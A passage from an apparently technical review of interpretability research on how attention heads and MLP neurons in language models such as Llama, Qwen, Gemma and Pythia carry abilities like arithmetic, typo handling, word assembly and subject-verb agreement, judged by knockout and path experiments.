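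Their method comes from compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Each run removes a small random share of the heads and yields one score on the task. For run $i$, they write

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score, $\beta_0$ the baseline score, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ is missing from the run and 0 otherwise, $x_j$ is the change that removing head $j$ causes, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A hundred equations cannot determine 1,024 unknowns, so the team uses Lasso regression, which picks the values that minimise

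$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

over $M$ runs. The second term adds a cost for every head with a non-zero effect, so the solution attributes the losses to few heads. In the search for mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, each run removed about 20 heads, and each head was missing from about two of the 100 runs. Suppose that accuracy collapses in runs 7 and 52. Two random sets of 20 share only 0.4 heads on average, so a head that is missing from both is the likeliest cause.

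The equation assumes that the effects of heads add up, and two redundant heads would be removed together in only about 0.04 of those 100 runs. The search will therefore usually miss such a pair.

The table shows the average loss in each ability after Bair and colleagues knocked out its top five heads. Losses in mathematics (the GSM8K test), coding (MBPP) and rhyming are in percentage points of accuracy. The loss in swearing is the percentage fall in the number of swear words the model produced.

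| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

Average accuracy on four general tests of knowledge and language fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Knocking out five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points and changed seven other scores by less than 3 points each. Knocking out the mathematics heads with mean values instead of zeros still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the choice of zero made little difference.

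Some of these losses come mostly from one or two heads. In one search on Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single head in layer 11 cut swearing by 82%, and removing a single head in the first layer lowered rhyming from 65.5% to 46.9%. Two heads, in layers 15 and 16, account for most of the loss in mathematics. An earlier study of arithmetic found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Both heads come before layer 18, so they could pass information to the 28 neurons there that Feucht and colleagues found doing addition in the same model, although neither team knocked out both the heads and the neurons.

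The swearing results are the least reliable. The test has only 12 prompts, six of which were also used to find the heads, and repeated searches gave very different losses (the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-14B is 30 points). The results also don't consistently support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localise abilities more strongly. In the Llama models, the loss in rhyming shrinks as model size increases, and among the Qwen models, the largest model loses the least in mathematics.

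A head that looks specific to mathematics could instead help with writing long answers, because the general tests are multiple choice while GSM8K and MBPP require a written solution. In Llama-3.1-8B this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because knocking out the same heads lowered accuracy by 60 points on plain sums, which need no long answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, knocking out the five GSM8K heads lowered accuracy on plain sums only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so those heads evidently matter for something in GSM8K other than arithmetic.

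Bair and colleagues also excluded "universal heads", whose removal damages nearly everything. Knocking out one such head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K from 78.5% to 1.2% and the general average by 38 points, and the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. Excluding these heads makes the remaining ones look more selective as a group.

The selected heads are necessary for an ability but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only those heads and knocked out most of the others, performance was poor. They describe abilities as localised "to sparse sets of attention heads rather than individual neurons", but they tested no neurons, so their experiments support only the claim about attention heads.

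### When a head knockout misleads

A coding mistake can make a head knockout remove the wrong values. Programs usually join the outputs of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by an output matrix. Zeroing a head's part of the vector removes only that head if it is done before the multiplication. Afterwards, the matrix has mixed the heads, so zeroing the same entries removes part of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares these two methods on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. Their rankings of the heads were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their top fives had no head in common. With the correct method, the ranking was nearly identical on new data, and knocking out the top five did far more damage than 1,000 random draws. Bair and colleagues recovered two heads with known roles in arithmetic,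 which suggests that their knockouts removed the intended heads.

The number of heads removed also matters. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports mean knockouts of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage. Removing the five heads that attended most strongly in the expected way destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of it, while removing an equally large random set of the other heads destroyed only 2.9%. But in GPT-Neo, an older model from the same developer, random sets matched to the group in size destroyed 63.5%, and random sets also matched in layers destroyed 97.1%, so the knockout there provides little evidence that the ability depends on the group in particular.

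These five heads came from a ranking by attention, whereas Bair and colleagues ranked heads by the damage their removal causes. A head can show the expected attention pattern and still contribute little, so a small loss from removing five such heads does not prove that the ability needs hundreds of heads.

### Putting a word together from its letters

Tokenizers often split misspelt and scrambled words into several pieces, as they do with *RUNNING* in capitals. Two studies looked at how attention helps to put those pieces together.

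In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning *relationship* into *relatinioshp*, and gave them to three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In each layer, they compared the vector at the scrambled word's last token with the vector of the intact word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. By the last layer, words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled reached a similarity close to 1, while fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5. Blanking out the rest of the sentence made almost no difference, so the models seem to recover the word mainly from its own letters.

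Wang and colleagues then measured how much attention each head directs from a word's last token to all of that word's tokens. In the one-billion-parameter model, a few heads consistently attended this way, including heads 2 and 3 in the first layer and heads 14, 24 and 25 in the last. They conclude that the model relies mostly on these "form-sensitive" heads. But they did not knock out or restore any heads, so the evidence shows only where attention goes. The measure also favours scrambled words, because it adds up attention over all of a word's tokens. Every intact word in the test was a single token, and scrambling usually broke it into several. The same problem weakened the evidence that capital letters attract attention.

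Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They split whole questions into single letters and checked whether the original tokens reappeared inside the model. A token counted as recovered if its input embedding was among the five in the vocabulary that best matched the model's internal vector at at least one letter. On the easier of two science tests, the share of tokens recovered in each model's best layer was 97% for Gemma-2-9B, 70% for Llama-3.2-3B and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B.

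Yang and colleagues then blocked attention between letters of the same word. Blocking it in the first five layers reduced recovery substantially, and blocking it from the early layers onward also reduced accuracy. This is causal evidence that attention assembles words from their letters. Attention is the only way the architecture lets information pass between letters, so the new finding is that the early layers matter. The intervention affected every head at once, so it does not show how many heads are involved. Neurons may still recognise the assembled word.

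Recovery is also a poor guide to accuracy when comparing models. Splitting the questions into letters lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 2.3 points, even though Qwen recovered the fewest tokens, and lowered Llama's by 35.8 points. Qwen may represent recovered words in a form that does not match the input embeddings.

### Typo neurons and typo heads

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) tested neurons and heads on the same misspelt text, in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each model had to name the word that matched a definition, such as *cygnet* for *a young swan*. The team kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly, so accuracy on clean text starts at 1.00. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of the definition, which could turn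 *young* into *youneg*.

A typo does two things at once. It changes the spelling, and it often splits the word into more tokens. To separate the two, Tsuji and colleagues made a third version in which the spelling is correct but the word has as many tokens as the misspelt one, for instance *y* and *oung*. A neuron's score is

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

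where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on each version. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.9 on split text and 1.0 on misspelt text. Its score is only 0.1, because it responds mostly to the splitting. The top 0.5% of neurons became the "typo neurons".

For heads, the team measured how concentrated the attention is. For the token in position $m$, they took the KL divergence between the head's attention weights and an even spread over all $m$ positions, and divided it by $\log_2 m$. The result is 1 if all the attention goes to one token and 0 if the attention is spread evenly. With eight tokens and attention shared equally between two of them, it is 2/3. A head's score compares the three versions of the text in the same way as a neuron's score, and the team called the 1.5% of heads with the largest scores in either direction "typo heads". In the most extreme cases, typos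 made a head spread its attention more widely.

The table shows accuracy on clean and misspelt definitions, in that order, after zero knockouts.

| Model | Intact | Without typo neurons | Without random neurons | Without typo heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.81, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.89, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.76 |
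| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00, 0.69 | 0.73, 0.46 | 0.91, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.79 | 0.97, 0.89 | 0.18, 0.17 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.83, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.93 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.00, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.91 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.97, 0.88 |
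| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.80 | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.39, 0.37 | 0.55, 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.00, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.99, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.85 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.18, 0.16 |

Removing the typo neurons harms every model more than removing random neurons does, but it also lowers accuracy on clean text. If these neurons mainly repaired typos, removing them should widen the gap between clean and misspelt accuracy. The gap widens in only three models, all of them Qwen. In Qwen2.5 14B, for instance, it grows from 0.05 to 0.10, while removing random neurons leaves it at 0.05. In the other seven models it stays the same or shrinks. In Llama 3.2 1B it shrinks slightly, as accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.73 on clean text and from 0.69 to 0.46 on misspelt text. Measured as a proportion, there is a small effect in that model, since misspelt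 accuracy drops from 69% of clean accuracy to 63%, compared with 67% after removing random neurons. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the typo neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure.

The head results are harder to interpret, because removing random heads often does as much damage as removing the typo heads, or more. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on clean text falls to 0.10 without the typo heads and to 0.09 without random heads. Removing the typo heads does clearly more damage than removing random ones only in the two smaller Qwen models and the smallest Gemma, and in all three the accuracy gap between clean and misspelt text shrinks. The typo heads in these models seem to help with naming words from definitions, whether or not the definitions contain typos.

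It isn't clear why knocking out random heads did so much damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1.5% means about 15 heads, and Bair and colleagues found that knocking out five random heads barely affected most tests. The team ran each experiment only once, but an unlucky draw that included a universal head is an unlikely explanation. Fifteen random heads would include at least one of that model's three universal heads only about 4% of the time, and the collapse happened in all three Llama models. If knocking out random heads also destroys an ability, the test cannot show which heads that ability needs.

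The sets also differ in size. In Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5% of neurons is about 2,290 neurons with 28 million weights, while the 15 heads have about 20 million. Knocking out the heads caused the larger loss even though it removed fewer weights. This doesn't show that heads repair typos, because knocking out random heads caused the larger loss too.

#### Repairing a typo, or suffering from one

Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores pick out any component that behaves differently when the text contains a typo, so the scores cannot distinguish components that repair the typo from those that the typo disrupts. In their examples from Gemma 2 9B, a head in layer 5 responds to related meanings and appears to use synonyms to make up for the misspelt word, whereas the typo simply interferes with a head in layer 2 that recognises sentence boundaries. The layer 2 head would be worth examining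 in a study of capital letters, because a model has to detect a sentence boundary before it can capitalise the next word.

Replacing a head's activity with its activity from clean text could help to show whether the typo disrupts the head or the head repairs the typo. If the typo disrupts the head, the replacement should improve the answer. If the head repairs the typo, its unusual activity is the repair, so the replacement should bring no improvement and might make the answer worse. Using the correctly spelled version with the same number of tokens as the clean text would make the positions line up. Tsuji and colleagues did not run this test on neurons or heads.

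In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the prompts of five language models by shuffling letters or replacing words. They also trained two small transformers, which have attention heads but no neurons, to continue number sequences, and then corrupted some of the numbers. In each damaged run, they restored the clean activity at one position, rather than in a single component, and measured how much the correct token's score changed.

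At the first layer of the larger number model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring clean positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from restoring the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same pattern, but the change happened at different depths. Heads must contribute to this shift because only attention moves information between positions.

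The small models also show that a transformer can recover from some kinds of damage without neurons. The result does not depend on any one group of heads within a layer. When Garg and Beck removed four, six or all eight heads from a layer, accuracy stayed close to normal on average across the layers they tried, although an average could hide one layer that matters. However, continuing a number sequence is much simpler than reading a misspelt word. In the language models, the team restored each layer's whole output, which combines the contributions of heads and neurons, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recovery comes from each.

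### Repetition: sets of similar weight

A simpler task gives a fairer comparison of size. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to label another. Strings that follow a pattern, such as *XHXH*, had one meaningless label, and random strings, such as *ZEWF*, had another. They tested the neurons whose average activation rises most when a model starts repeating itself, and induction heads, chosen by their attention to earlier copies of a passage. Both sets were chosen without using the labelling task, so they were not fitted to it.

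Zeroing up to 250 of these neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered the share of patterned strings the model labelled correctly by as much as 60%. Doing the same in early or middle layers had only a modest effect. Removing one induction head had little effect, but removing three or more lowered the share by about 75% on the letter tasks and by 53% to 63% on similar tasks with pairs of words. Removing both the neurons and the induction heads almost eliminated pattern recognition.

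The 250 neurons have about 3.1 million weights and the three heads about 3.9 million, so the two sets are roughly equal in size. Knocking out either set did similar damage, though knocking out the heads did somewhat more. This is the closest match in size of all the comparisons between neurons and heads on a single task, although Doan and colleagues did not set out to match weights.

It is less certain what the model lost. Knocking out the neurons made it better at labelling random strings, and removing three heads did the same on the letter tasks. A model that gives the "random" label more often will get more random strings right and more patterned strings wrong, even if it recognises patterns as well as before. Measuring the margin between the two labels on matched pairs of strings would distinguish a stronger preference for "random" from a weaker ability to recognise patterns. Doan and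 colleagues compared these neurons with randomly chosen ones, but did not restore the neurons or the heads.

### Knowledge about cultures

The evidence suggests that factual knowledge depends more on neurons than on attention. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) studied questions about everyday life in different countries. They gave each unit a gradient-based attribution score, subtracted its score on the same questions with the content removed, and excluded units that merely respond to country names. In Gemma 3 12B, they then masked the top-ranked MLP neurons and the top-ranked attention units separately, in growing numbers. Masking the neurons substantially lowered accuracy on cultural questions but didn't affect two sentence-comparison tests. Masking the attention units had a smaller effect overall, but it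 also affected one of those two tests.

An "attention unit" here is a single number in a query, key or value vector, not a whole head, and this biases the comparison toward neurons. The team masked a neuron by zeroing its gate value, which makes the whole activation zero. Zeroing one number in a query removes only one term from the sum that determines how well the query matches a key, and the head still uses the rest. The sets also differ in size, because the team selected a percentage of each kind of unit. Knocking out a set of heads with as many weights as the neurons might do much more damage.

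In their main experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues pooled 1% of the neurons with 0.2% of the attention units. Masking the resulting 8,087 units in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on one cultural test from 64% to 38% (chance is 25%), while masking random sets of the same size left it at 64%. The control is sound, and the result was similar in five other models, but masking both kinds of unit together cannot show how the function is divided between them. Most of the selected units are neurons in early and middle layers, though the highest-ranked unit belongs to a query vector in layer 15. The main experiments involved no restoration.

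### Damage to whole weight matrices

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested whether damage to attention causes different kinds of error from damage to MLP blocks. They borrowed their method from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In five models with about a billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, they zeroed 25% to 100% of one weight matrix in one layer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, then checked the damaged models' answers to 20 prompts for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or invented words.

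Damage to attention caused symptoms almost as often as damage to an MLP block, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of answers compared with 59.4%. The mix of symptoms differed slightly more than chance would explain. Unclear meaning was 2.7 percentage points more common after MLP damage, and most other differences were around one point or less. One Gemma model wrote *The boy is pushing the girl* over and over when its attention key matrix in layer 12 was removed, and produced little but the word *the* when its MLP gate matrix in layer 1 was removed.

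Roll and colleagues say that MLP damage makes content vaguer and attention damage impairs fluency and word sounds. The claim about attention is doubtful, because false starts, one of their fluency symptoms, were about one point more common after MLP damage, and symptoms involving word sounds appeared in only about 0.2% of answers overall.

The study matched MLP and attention damage by model, layer and the fraction of weights removed. The number of weights removed could still differ widely, since a layer's gate matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 14 times as many weights as its key matrix. To address this, the study also paired MLP and attention damage that changed next-token probabilities by similar amounts, in two of the models. The symptoms still differed by a median of 28 points on a measure that combines all of them, but each pair rests on only 20 prompts, so much of that difference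 could be noise. In a separate check on Gemma, two random choices of which weights to remove from the same matrix gave a difference of 13.5 points, compared with 17.3 between the key matrix and the MLP matrices.

Roll and colleagues did not restore anything they had damaged, and damaging whole matrices cannot show whether a function depends on a few heads or a few neurons. It may not even reveal an effect in larger models. In a seven-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the difference between attention and MLP blocks reappeared only when the team damaged several layers at once.

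## How do neurons and heads work together on one function?

Knocking out heads and neurons separately cannot show how they work together, so researchers have to follow a signal from one component to the next. Yao and colleagues did this in October 2026 for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, which has one billion parameters and 16 layers (numbered 0 to 15). Each layer has eight heads and 8,192 plain neurons.

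### From subject to verb in pythia-1b

The prompts come in pairs such as *The guard near the doctors* and *The guards near the doctors*. The verb has to agree with the subject, *guard* or *guards*, but the model predicts it at *doctors*, which may differ from the subject in number. The model has to detect whether the subject is plural, move that information to the last word, and use it to favor singular verbs (*is*, *was*, *has*) or plural ones (*are*, *were*, *have*).

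Yao and colleagues intervened on every head at the last word, one at a time, to find which ones move the information. They scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. Head 7 in layer 13 scored 67%, and the next highest, head 2 in layer 15, scored 14%. They chose neurons mainly by attribution score on 400 pairs of sentences, and added a few whose output vectors point along the direction that encodes number. This gave them 21 candidates, and they dropped the three that mattered least.

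Ten of the remaining 18 neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They activate on plural nouns, with average activations between 1.0 and 3.6, and stay close to zero on singular nouns and words that are not nouns. Yao and colleagues call them amplifiers because they strengthen the plural signal as it passes through the layers.

The other eight act at the last word, in layers 14 and 15, after head 7 has delivered the signal. Three promote the correct verb. One of these three has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and it promotes *are*, *were* and *have*. Another has the opposite pattern. The remaining five work against the correct verb, and knocking out all five increases the model's margin for the correct verb by about 25%.

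### Testing the path between a neuron and a head

A neuron and a head may both matter for agreement without having anything to do with each other. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the connections, using two differences in sufficiency:

$$R_{n \to h} = \mathrm{Suff}(n) - \mathrm{Suff}(n;\, h \text{ blocked}), \qquad R_{h \to n} = \mathrm{Suff}(h) - \mathrm{Suff}(h;\, n \text{ restored})$$

The left-hand formula applies when neuron $n$ comes before head $h$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that swapping the neuron's activity for its value on the contrasting sentence moves the margin 6% of the way toward the other verb. The team repeats the swap while the head still receives the original information from the neuron's position, and the margin moves only 1%. The other five percentage points must have travelled through the head. When the neuron comes after the head, the team swaps the head's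 output and then restores the neuron's original activation. The part of the effect that disappears had passed through the neuron.

They applied this test to the 32 top-ranked neurons at the subject, the preposition and the last word. In the finished model, most of the neurons on both sides of head 7 in layer 13 worked mainly through it.

### How much of agreement the circuit accounts for

Together, the 18 neurons and the head have a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The intact model's margin for the correct verb is 3.48. Replacing the activity of all 19 components with averages lowers the margin to 0.76. Replacing it with their activity from the contrasting sentence lowers the margin to −2.29, whereas changing the subject itself would lower it to −3.48.

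For comparison, Yao and colleagues intervened on the head together with every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 115,000 in all. The scores rose only to 83% and 88%. They also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activity of all the other neurons in that group with their activity on sentences whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The margin stayed at 3.54, so the model uses very little information about number from those neurons here.

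The head alone scores 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency. Adding the neurons raises these scores by 11 and 15 points. Most of this gain probably comes from routes that bypass the head, because swapping the head's output already replaces any effect that subject neurons have through it and changes any later neuron that depends only on the head.

Inside the head, the signal is simpler still. The head computes 256 numbers before its output matrix, and Yao and colleagues trained a single direction $v$ through that space so that swapping activity along it would change the verb. They could then knock out this direction alone:

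$$x' = x + (\bar{x}\cdot v - x \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $x$ is the head's vector and $\bar{x}$ is its average. If $x$ measures 3 along $v$ and the average measures 0.5, the formula subtracts $2.5v$ and leaves the other 255 directions unchanged. The single direction scored 71% on both measures, slightly more than the whole head. Training had selected $v$ for this effect, so the result for the other 255 directions is stronger evidence. Knocking them all out raised the margin slightly, to 3.64, so the head supports agreement only through its component along $v$.

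The circuit also works on sentence types that played no part in the search.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition (used in the search) | *The guard near the doctors* | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | *The guard that liked the doctor* | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | *The guard that the doctor liked* | 76% | 80% |
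| Nothing in between | *The guard* | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | *The origins of Imagism* | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as *runs* and *run*. It fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in *The guard near the doctors often*. In that test, the swap lowered the margin from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still preferred the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end may be specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase. A study of capital letters could have the same problem, because neurons found at full stops may have no role after a question mark or a line break.

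### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit starts in layer 1 because layer 0's MLP block was too important to include. Replacing that block's output at the subject with its average more than halved the probability of the correct verb, while doing the same in layer 5 had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues think layer 0 may build the number signal that the ten amplifiers then strengthen.

It also leaves out some of the heads that move the subject's number between words. Sufficiency was 0.38 when the team swapped only what head 7 takes from the subject, and 0.18 when they swapped only what it takes from the preposition. A preposition such as *near* has no number of its own, so at least one earlier head must have brought the subject's number there. The weaker channel through head 2 in layer 15 is missing as well.

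Eighteen neurons and one head can account for most of the effect, but accounting for nearly all of it takes far more neurons. A set of 1,024 neurons, together with the relevant heads, reached 98% necessity and 99% sufficiency. Yao and colleagues say they chose the 18 partly by judgement and do not claim that it is the smallest or best set.

### Dividing steps, not functions

Agreement can't be sensibly divided into a share for neurons and a share for heads, because the shares add up to more than 100%. The 31 top-ranked neurons at the subject are enough to reach 50% on both measures without the head, and the head reaches 67% without them. If these contributions were separate, knocking out both would remove about 117% of the margin, and the model would lean toward the wrong verb. But knocking out the head together with all the neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12 and all the neurons at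 the last word in layers 14 and 15 removed only 83%. The losses overlap because both knockouts interrupt the same signal.

Neurons and heads in pythia-1b therefore handle different steps. Neurons detect and strengthen the plural, a head moves it, and neurons help turn it into a verb. The architecture requires only that a head do the moving. In principle the head could also have promoted *are* directly.

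An earlier study, Ferrando and Costa-jussà's *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), found a similar relay in Gemma 2B. One head, by coincidence also head 7 in layer 13, adds the subject's number to the stream along a single direction. Most of the direct push toward the right verb comes from MLP blocks, and one neuron dominates in the most influential of these. This neuron is gated, so it can promote plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. The activation of a neuron without a gate can barely go below zero, which may be why pythia-1b has separate neurons for the two. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences, the model switched from singular to plural verbs. They link the head to the neuron by how well the head's output matches one of the neuron's two input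 vectors, which is weaker evidence than a path test.

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no circuit in GPT-2 whose removal substantially impaired subject-verb agreement, and suggests that several circuits may compute the subject's number redundantly.

Few studies have knocked out heads and neurons both separately and together. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) did this in Llama and Mistral models, for a preference the models show on prompts about culture. It blocked the relevant connections in the heads, knocked out the 20 or 40 neurons that most strongly promoted the same answer, and then did both at once. The effects were not fully independent, which suggests that the heads and neurons partly share a pathway. The test used only 66 prompts, so the evidence is modest.

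### The components change while the behaviour stays the same

Yao and colleagues also examined copies of pythia-1b saved during training. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it got 99% of the pairs right, compared with 95% at the end. The components behind this performance kept changing after step 2,000. In the table, the neuron count is the number of top-ranked subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures, and each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

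| Training step | Subject neurons | Head 7, layer 15 | Head 7, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

Many of the neurons stayed in use, but the head they were linked to changed. Path tests linked them to the head in layer 15 early in training, then to both heads, and finally to the head in layer 13. Yao and colleagues cannot say why this happens, but they suggest that the early, diffuse circuit serves as scaffolding for a more specialised one.

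They repeated the analysis on ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m. The leading head changed in six of them. Loss jumped suddenly during two of the runs, and in the other eight the final count of subject neurons ranged from 6 to 58. In one of the two disrupted runs, none of the 12 neurons that mattered at step 50,000 were among the 30 that mattered at the end, even though the model could still do agreement. Which neurons and which head carry a function therefore depends partly on chance during training, and the sequence of steps is a more stable finding.

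### Heads that activate a neuron in some contexts

Other links between heads and neurons are more selective than the relay for agreement. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose output vectors closely match a single token and so promote it. They collected the prompts that most activate each neuron and looked for earlier heads whose output matches the neuron's input vector on some of those prompts but not others.

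Attention heads can determine the contexts in which a neuron promotes a word. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes *as*, and one head helps activate it after *will be available as early* and *would reach as high*, but not after *other kinds of work, such*. Another neuron promotes *number*. One head activates it in rankings, such as *debuted at number one*, and a different head activates it for identifiers, such as *passport number*. Capitals at the start of a sentence could work the same way, with one neuron promoting *The* and separate heads activating it in prose and in headings, but nobody has tested this.

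These examples are among the clearest. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head is active, then predict the head's activity on new prompts from that description alone. The average score was 0.575, while guessing would give about 0.5. Zeroing a head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head was active, and the difference was statistically significant. The drop was small, possibly because other heads respond to the same contexts or backup heads take over. Zeroing a head also removes everything else it does, so the result does not show that the effect passed through the neuron.

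### Heads that summarise the text for neurons

Some neurons respond to the general character of a text, which no single earlier word determines. The first-layer heads that Gibson studied in GPT-2 Small supply this kind of information. Normally, the weight a head gives to one token depends on all the others, because the weights must add up to 1. In six of the heads, the total that the model divides by to make this happen stays fairly steady from text to text, so Gibson treated it as a constant. Each token then makes its own contribution, and what the heads add to the input of neuron $j$ is roughly

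$$\sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ depends only on how far back token $x_i$ is, and $c_j(x_i)$ depends on which token it is. The approximation puts about 5% of the attention in the wrong places.

Gibson could calculate these contributions from the model's weights, using one sample text to set the constants. For neuron 704, *favour*, *centre* and *London* have large positive contributions, while *favor*, *center* and *Texas* have large negative ones. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by adding up these contributions. None of the six heads needs to represent the distinction, since each only averages over tokens and the neuron's input vector picks out the relevant part. The calculation shows what drives the neuron, but not whether the neuron affects how the model spells.

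### Neurons that switch heads off

Neurons also influence heads. Heads must always attend to something, so when the text contains nothing for them to copy, many put most of their attention on the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes this as a way for a head to do approximately nothing. One head in Gemma 7B becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mostly to the first token.

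Attention to the first token weakens a head's output because that token's value vector usually produces very little output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output for the first token is 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, only 0.1 is left for the other tokens. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.5 makes the rest of its output five times as strong.

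Some neurons control how much a head attends to the first token. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 adds a vector that makes head 0 in layer 5 attend more to that token. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution from the input to that head alone, the head's attention to the first token fell and its output grew. The intervention is precise, but the researchers measured the head's output and not the model's predictions, so the result does not tie the neuron to any particular function.

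Neurons also help draw heads' attention to the first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first attention layer marks this token as different. A small set of "sink neurons" then makes its vector unusually large, which is associated with the heavy attention it receives. Later heads attend to the token, and other neurons adjust how much. Disabling a neuron at any point in this sequence could look like the loss of a head.

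### Induction heads and confidence neurons

A longer chain connects induction heads to neurons that regulate confidence. Stolfo and colleagues studied six of these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The neurons' output vectors are large but lie in directions that hardly affect any token's score directly. They change the scores through the final rescaling, which divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which makes the first about 7.4 times as probable as the second. If a neuron doubles the size of the stream without changing the part that determines the scores, the scores become 2 and 1. The first token is then only about 2.7 times as probable, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

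Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, in which induction heads can predict each next token. Neuron 2378 became much more active in the second copy. When the team capped its activity there at its first-copy average, the spread of the model's predictions narrowed by up to 70%. The neuron evidently keeps the model from assigning too high a probability to the repetition continuing. The effect was smaller in naturally repeated phrases, up to 20%.

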